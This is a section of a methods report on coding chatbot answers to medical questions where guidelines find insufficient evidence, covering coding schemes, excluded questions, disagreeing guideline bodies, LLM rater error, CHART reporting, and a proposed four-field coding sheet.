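### Two answers under five coding schemes

| Scheme | Answer 1 ("not recommended") | Answer 2 ("isn't enough evidence") |
|---|---|---|
| Match or no match | Open, probably no match | Match |
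| Four categories | Recommends against, or equivocation | Lack of evidence, or equivocation |
| Accurate plus over-conclusive | Over-conclusive, and possibly accurate too | Accurate |
| Concordant or nonconcordant | Nonconcordant | Concordant |
| Exclusion | No code, because nobody asks the question | No code, because nobody asks the question |

The phrase "not recommended" makes answer 1 hard to code. A rater who can choose only between match and no match, as in Johnson and Gaissmaier's main test, could accept the answer as literally true, because the Task Force does not recommend the test. The rater could also reject it as advice against testing, which is how most patients would probably understand it.

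Answer 1 recommends against the test and then refers the user to a doctor, so a rater with four categories has to decide which half to code. Equivocation is the more likely code because this referral, unlike the one in the syphilis answer, is for the decision itself. But answer 2 ends with the same referral, so a rater could code it as equivocation too. A developer could then replace answer 1 with answer 2 on every I statement and see little change in the results.

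Under the spine researchers' codes, answer 1 is over-conclusive because it gives advice where the guideline gives none. The teams could disagree on whether it is also accurate. Duey and colleagues required only that an accurate answer not contradict the guideline, and answer 1 arguably doesn't. Kayastha and colleagues counted a definitive recommendation made on insufficient evidence as inaccurate, so their reviewers would have had to decide whether the advice was still definitive when it included "ask your doctor".

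The rules in the concordance studies give a clearer result for this answer. Ahmed and colleagues required answers to include every major point of the guideline, and answer 1 leaves out the main one. Megafu and colleagues failed Gemini for nearly the same words about acupuncture. Some scales can't show the mistake. For example, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* puts D grades and I statements on a single level.

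### Questions left out of the count

Excluding questions can affect a reported rate more than any of these codes, because a model can't get an excluded question wrong. In the conference abstract *Performance of ChatGPT on Corroborating North American Spine Society Clinical Guidelines*, Hoang, Liou and colleagues started with the 18 questions in the NASS guideline on pinched nerves in the neck. They dropped four because the guideline graded the evidence as insufficient. For the other 14, they scored ChatGPT by counting how many of 100 key phrases from the guideline appeared in its answers. The four dropped questions may have been awkward to score this way, because a statement that evidence is insufficient contains few phrases to count.

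The abstract of the full paper, *An analysis of ChatGPT recommendations for the diagnosis and treatment*, mentions 14 guideline questions but not the four that the team dropped. If those four had been counted and GPT-4 had failed them all, its score would have been 14 out of 18, or 78%, instead of 14 out of 14.

The result for the 14 remaining questions also depended heavily on the scoring method. GPT-4's answers contained 46% of the key phrases, yet a senior spine surgeon judged every answer consistent with current best practice. The phrase count was reported as "accuracy" in the conference abstract and "completeness" in the paper. The headline accuracy for the same model and guideline could therefore have been 45% or 100%.

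Ohlsen, Pirkle and colleagues (2025), in *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament*, removed more, keeping only the 11 AAOS statements on knee ligament and meniscus injuries that were of strong or moderate strength. They also considered the guideline on osteochondritis dissecans, a condition in which a piece of bone and cartilage loosens inside a joint. Only one of its recommendations was strong or moderate, so they dropped the guideline, which excluded the whole condition from the study because of limited evidence.

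ChatGPT agreed with nine of the 11 statements and Gemini with eight. Ohlsen and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion could have introduced selection bias. They still conclude that these chatbots generally give patients information in line with guidelines for lower-limb sports surgery, but the results support this only for the recommendations with stronger evidence. They also describe both "limited" and "consensus" statements as resting solely on expert opinion, but that description fits only the "consensus" statements.

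A test can also leave out open questions without anyone deciding to remove them. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google test with 3,200 core scenarios, which software generated from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. BMJ Best Practice gives expert opinion where evidence is scarce or equivocal, and the software checks that every path through a treatment decision tree ends in a completed plan. Such a test would probably include few questions whose correct answer is that nobody knows.

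The USPSTF data show how large the effect of exclusion can be. Without the 58 I statements, 84 recommendations remain, and weighting the published rates by the number of recommendations in each grade gives, for wave 1:

(14 × 84.8% + 40 × 72.9% + 8 × 91.8% + 22 × 61.7%) / 84 ≈ 74%

| Recommendations counted | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 142 | 55% | 68% |
| Grades A to D (84) | about 74% | about 86% |
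| Grades A and B only (54) | about 76% | about 86% |

These figures are approximate because the published rates omit the answers on which the rater's two runs disagreed, 220 in wave 1 and 45 in wave 2. The rate for grades A to D is between about 71% and 76% in wave 1 and between about 85% and 87% in wave 2, depending on how many of the omitted answers concerned I statements.

Excluding I statements would have made the models look much better in each year, but the gain from one wave to the next would still have been about 12 percentage points. A model that never reported an evidence gap could score 100% on grades A to D, but no more than 59% on the full list.

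Excluding I statements is reasonable when researchers want to know whether a model repeats established advice. Avnat and colleagues needed services with a known benefit because they measured how many years of life each choice would add, and nobody can calculate that for a service with an I statement. But a rate from such a study shouldn't be treated as the model's general agreement with a guideline.

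### When guideline bodies disagree

So far, an answer that endorses a service with an I statement has been counted as unfaithful to the Task Force, but such an answer is not necessarily wrong. *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* (2023), an article for family doctors, notes that other organisations often recommend services for which the Task Force finds too little evidence. It adds that the Task Force can lag behind other guideline producers on some common interventions because of its standard. The delay is a drawback when an intervention turns out to work, but it also avoids endorsing interventions that turn out to be useless or harmful.

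Expert bodies can disagree widely about injections for knee osteoarthritis. In *Injection-Based Management of Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, Pavone, Vescio and colleagues (2021) compared five guidelines on corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, and platelet-rich plasma (PRP), which clinicians prepare from the patient's own blood. The table is based on their account.

| Body | Corticosteroid injection | PRP injection |
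|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, 2013 | Unable to recommend for or against | Among the treatments "not recommended" |
| Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, 2018 | Could be offered for short-term relief | Recommends against, for lack of high-quality evidence |
| Osteoarthritis Research Society International, 2019 | Conditionally recommends | Strongly recommends against, because preparations vary too much |
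| American College of Rheumatology, 2019 | Strongly recommends | Strongly recommends against, for the same reason |
| European League Against Rheumatism, 2020 | Indicated when pain flares up | Not recommended, for lack of evidence |

A chatbot that suggested a steroid injection for a few weeks' relief would be coded as over-conclusive under the AAOS guideline but would agree with the other four guidelines. The guidelines date from 2013 to 2020, so newer research may explain some of the disagreement. But the evidence was far from decisive. Pavone and colleagues discuss five placebo-controlled trials of steroid injections, and most found no advantage over placebo.

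Panels differ in how they turn missing evidence about PRP into advice. The Australian college recommended against the injections because good evidence was lacking, whereas the USPSTF would respond to the same lack of evidence with an I statement, which advises neither for nor against. The answer "Not recommended, because good studies are lacking" is therefore faithful to the college's guideline but an error under the USPSTF's conventions.

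The AAOS entry on PRP is as ambiguous as answer 1. Pavone and colleagues scored it as a recommendation against, but anyone building an answer key for chatbots would need to check the guideline's wording before relying on that score. Pavone and colleagues also gave the Osteoarthritis Research Society's position on PRP a −1, although they describe it as a strong recommendation against, which their scale scores as −2. People who code guidelines evidently face some of the same difficulties as people who code chatbot answers.

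Whether an endorsement is an error depends on what else the answer includes. "Rheumatologists' guidelines recommend steroid injections for short-term relief, but the orthopaedic surgeons' academy found too little evidence to advise either way" is a good answer, even though it leans towards treatment. "Yes, steroid injections work well for knee arthritis" makes a disputed matter sound settled. Coders who compare each answer only with the academy's guideline could call both over-conclusive.

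### One named guideline as the answer key

The best argument for coding against a single named guideline is that other people can check the result. The text is fixed, coders don't need their own opinion of the treatment, and a later team can repeat the work. If coders accepted agreement with any respectable body, a model could pass whether it supported steroid injections or stayed neutral on them, and readers would learn very little from the result.

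The user may also care which body the answer names. An American who asks about screening has a practical reason to want the USPSTF's position in particular, because its grades affect US insurance coverage.

But most people who ask a chatbot about a test don't name a panel, and many live in countries where the USPSTF has no role. A model that follows Australian guidance for an Australian patient shouldn't be marked down for it. Panels' recommendations also become outdated at different speeds. According to the article for family doctors, the Task Force made 24 recommendations in 2022 and returns to a topic about every six or seven years. *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force at a Crossroads* (2026), written while the panel's meetings were on hold, counts five new recommendations in 2025 and none in 2026. The longer a panel is inactive, the more likely it is that a model's disagreement with it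 reflects newer evidence.

Bergamaschi and colleagues offer a partial solution. They compared the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, identified where the advice differs, and wrote 731 patient cases, each with two sets of marking criteria. Raters can then judge an answer by the guidance that applies where the patient lives. Web search reduced the models' shortfall on international guidance by 4.2 percentage points.

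The same method would suit I statements. Researchers could name the guideline they use for the main result and list beside it what other major bodies advise. They could then report endorsements that match another body's advice separately from those that match none, which are much more likely to be plain errors. The team would need to do this extra work only once for each question, however many models it tests.

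### Whether the raters are right

All these rates also depend on the people or programs that apply the rules, and an LLM rater that repeats its own verdicts may still be wrong. Wrong verdicts can move a result in either direction, and a standard correction from epidemiology shows by how much:

true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) / (correct-pass rate − false-pass rate)

The correct-pass rate is the share of matching answers that the rater accepts, and the false-pass rate is the share of non-matching answers that it accepts. Nobody has measured either rate for the rater in the USPSTF test, so the following numbers are invented. If the rater accepted 90% of matching answers and 15% of non-matching answers, the 40.7% concordance on I statements in wave 2 would mean that the true rate was about 34%. If it accepted 70% of matching answers and 5% of non-matching answers, the true rate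 would be about 55%.

A hand-coded sample of the answers would give estimates of both error rates and show whether a rater that is reliable on A recommendations still confuses "not recommended" with "no recommendation".

Bergamaschi and colleagues checked their LLM rater more thoroughly than most. They adjusted its prompt to fit physicians' ratings of AI-written plans for 200 scenarios, then tested whether its scores were repeatable and whether they changed with the order of the prompt, the use of lists or the length of the answer. Checking for length is useful because a long answer has more room for both a firm recommendation and a caveat. But they used the same 200 scenarios to adjust the prompt and to study doctors, so the rater may fit those cases better than new ones.

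Their study also includes a human comparison, which the USPSTF test lacked. Nine primary care doctors wrote management plans for the 200 scenarios, and the rater judged 50.5% of their unaided plans adherent. Only the top score on a four-point scale counted as adherent, so a plan with a minor deviation failed. Some of the doctors' deviations were probably mistakes, and others may have been sensible choices that the reference work didn't cover. A model's rate of 50% or 60% under a strict rule therefore doesn't show that it is worse than a doctor.

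Human raters need checking too. Only one surgeon judged the 14 answers in the full paper by Hoang and colleagues, so there is no agreement between raters to calculate. Two senior residents coded the knee answers for Ohlsen and colleagues and agreed closely (kappa 0.91), with the senior author settling disagreements. But their "neutral" code covered everything between full agreement and complete contradiction, so they could agree closely and still learn little about what the answers contained.

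### Single runs and small denominators

Most of the studies put each question to each model once, so they can't show whether a model's errors are consistent. This doesn't bias the overall rate, since lucky and unlucky answers should roughly cancel out over many questions. But a model that always endorses the same half of the services with an I statement would get about the same score as a model that endorses each of them half of the time, and only repeated runs would distinguish the two. With the second model, two people with the same question could get opposite advice.

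Hoang and colleagues report in a conference abstract that ChatGPT's score differed by 3% between days and by 3% to 6% depending on whether each question was asked in a new session. These changes are small, but an average can stay steady while individual answers change. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, a study of root canal treatment and related dental care, used a better design and tested five chatbots on three dates a week apart.

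Few guidelines contain enough insufficient-evidence statements to estimate a model's concordance rate precisely. In the shoulder study, Gemini gave concordant answers to two of five questions, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. Even if ChatGPT had correctly answered all four questions that Hoang and colleagues dropped, its true rate could have been as low as 40%. Keeping those four questions would therefore have provided little information about ChatGPT on their own, but a later review could have combined them with others.

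Estimating a rate with a margin of error of ±10 percentage points takes about 96 questions, assuming that the true rate is near 50% and that the questions are a random sample. The USPSTF list has 58 I statements. If a study is only about that list, it can include all 58, and sampling error comes only from the model's variation between runs. But 58 statements about prevention are a small and unusual sample for judging how models handle missing evidence in medicine generally.

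### What the CHART statement requires

Editors and researchers have tried to standardize reporting in this literature with the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was developed. The team reviewed 137 early studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. They then surveyed 531 people, including clinicians, researchers, editors and patients, and a panel of 48 settled on a checklist of 12 items with 39 subitems.

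Several of the subitems apply directly to statements that the evidence is insufficient. A completed form, *CHART Checklist*, shows that researchers must provide their prompts, the date and place of the queries, and all of the chatbot's answers. They must also define the "ground truth or reference standard" for a successful answer. Other subitems cover who evaluated the answers, whether the evaluators knew which chatbot wrote each one, and how the researchers chose the sample size.

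The requirement to publish all answers would help most, because readers could then apply their own coding rule, for instance to ChatGPT's answer about acupuncture in the shoulder study. Publishing exact prompts also matters. Ohlsen and colleagues word one question as "What type of surgery should I get for my torn ACL?" in the text but as "Should I get a repair or reconstruction for my torn ACL?" in a table. The second version is easier because it names the two options.

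CHART is a standard for reporting, so a study can comply with it and still use a poor coding rule. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, another completed form, lists "N/A" for the item on ground truth because the study had no reference standard. CHART's items on evaluation and sample size don't require researchers to report a separate result for insufficient-evidence statements or to check whether an LLM rater's verdicts are correct.

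Recent studies that follow CHART vary in how many outcomes they report separately. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* scores safety, accuracy, agreement with guidelines, empathy and readability, but not whether the chatbot acknowledges missing evidence. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* counts refusals as a separate outcome and found none in 100 answers. The refusal rate on insufficient-evidence statements is currently unknown, but would be known if more teams counted refusals separately.

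Reporting of model versions has improved. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined more than 11,000 records on language models in medicine. Among those that named a model, the share that identified the version or gave an equivalent detail rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026.

### A coding sheet with four separate fields

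Many problems with existing codes come from combining several features of an answer into one verdict. A coder who records each feature separately doesn't have to decide whether a referral outweighs a recommendation. The coding sheet proposed here has four fields.

| Field | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| Direction of advice | For; against; depends on stated facts about the user; none; unclear |
| Evidence gap | Stated, with what is missing; stated without detail; not stated |
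| Firmness | General rule; firm advice to this user; tentative advice; no advice |
| Referral | None; to make the decision; to carry out advice already given; only for symptoms; in place of an answer |

Coders use "unclear" under direction for phrases such as "not recommended", whose meaning they would otherwise have to guess. If many answers get this code, that is itself a finding, because patients will have trouble with the same wording.

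The next table applies the sheet to answers 1 and 2 and to the six constructed answers about vitamin D testing from the start of the report.

| Constructed answer | Direction | Evidence gap | Firmness | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 ("not recommended") | Unclear | Not stated | General rule | To make the decision |
| Answer 2 ("isn't enough evidence") | None | Stated without detail | No advice | To make the decision |
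| Refusal | None | Not stated | No advice | In place of an answer |
| Equivocation | None | Not stated | No advice | None |
| Accurate report of the gap | None | Stated, with what is missing | No advice | Only for symptoms |
| Endorsement | For | Not stated | Firm advice to this user | None |
| Advice against | Against | Not stated | Firm advice to this user | None |
| Firm rule | For | Not stated | General rule | None |

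Coders should fill in the sheet before they see the guideline's recommendation, so that knowing it doesn't affect how they read the chatbot's answer. They can then compare the same codes with any number of guidelines, and if a panel changes its recommendation, they only have to redo the comparison. Coders should also note any guideline body that the answer names, to help readers distinguish an attributed endorsement from an unsupported one.

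For an I statement, an answer is faithful if it states that the evidence is insufficient and either recommends neither for nor against the service or makes its advice depend on facts about the user. An answer that states the evidence is insufficient and then endorses the service goes beyond the guideline, but the user at least learns that the evidence is lacking. Such answers should be counted separately from endorsements that never mention the lack of evidence. Researchers should report the size of each group instead of a single concordance rate.

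Coders should also use the sheet on recommendations graded A to D, where the evidence field would show if a model's answers reported a lack of evidence for everything.

A first trial of the sheet wouldn't require new queries, because Johnson and Gaissmaier have made their data public. The ten models in wave 2 gave 580 baseline answers to questions about I statements. At two minutes an answer, each coder would need about 19 hours to read them all.
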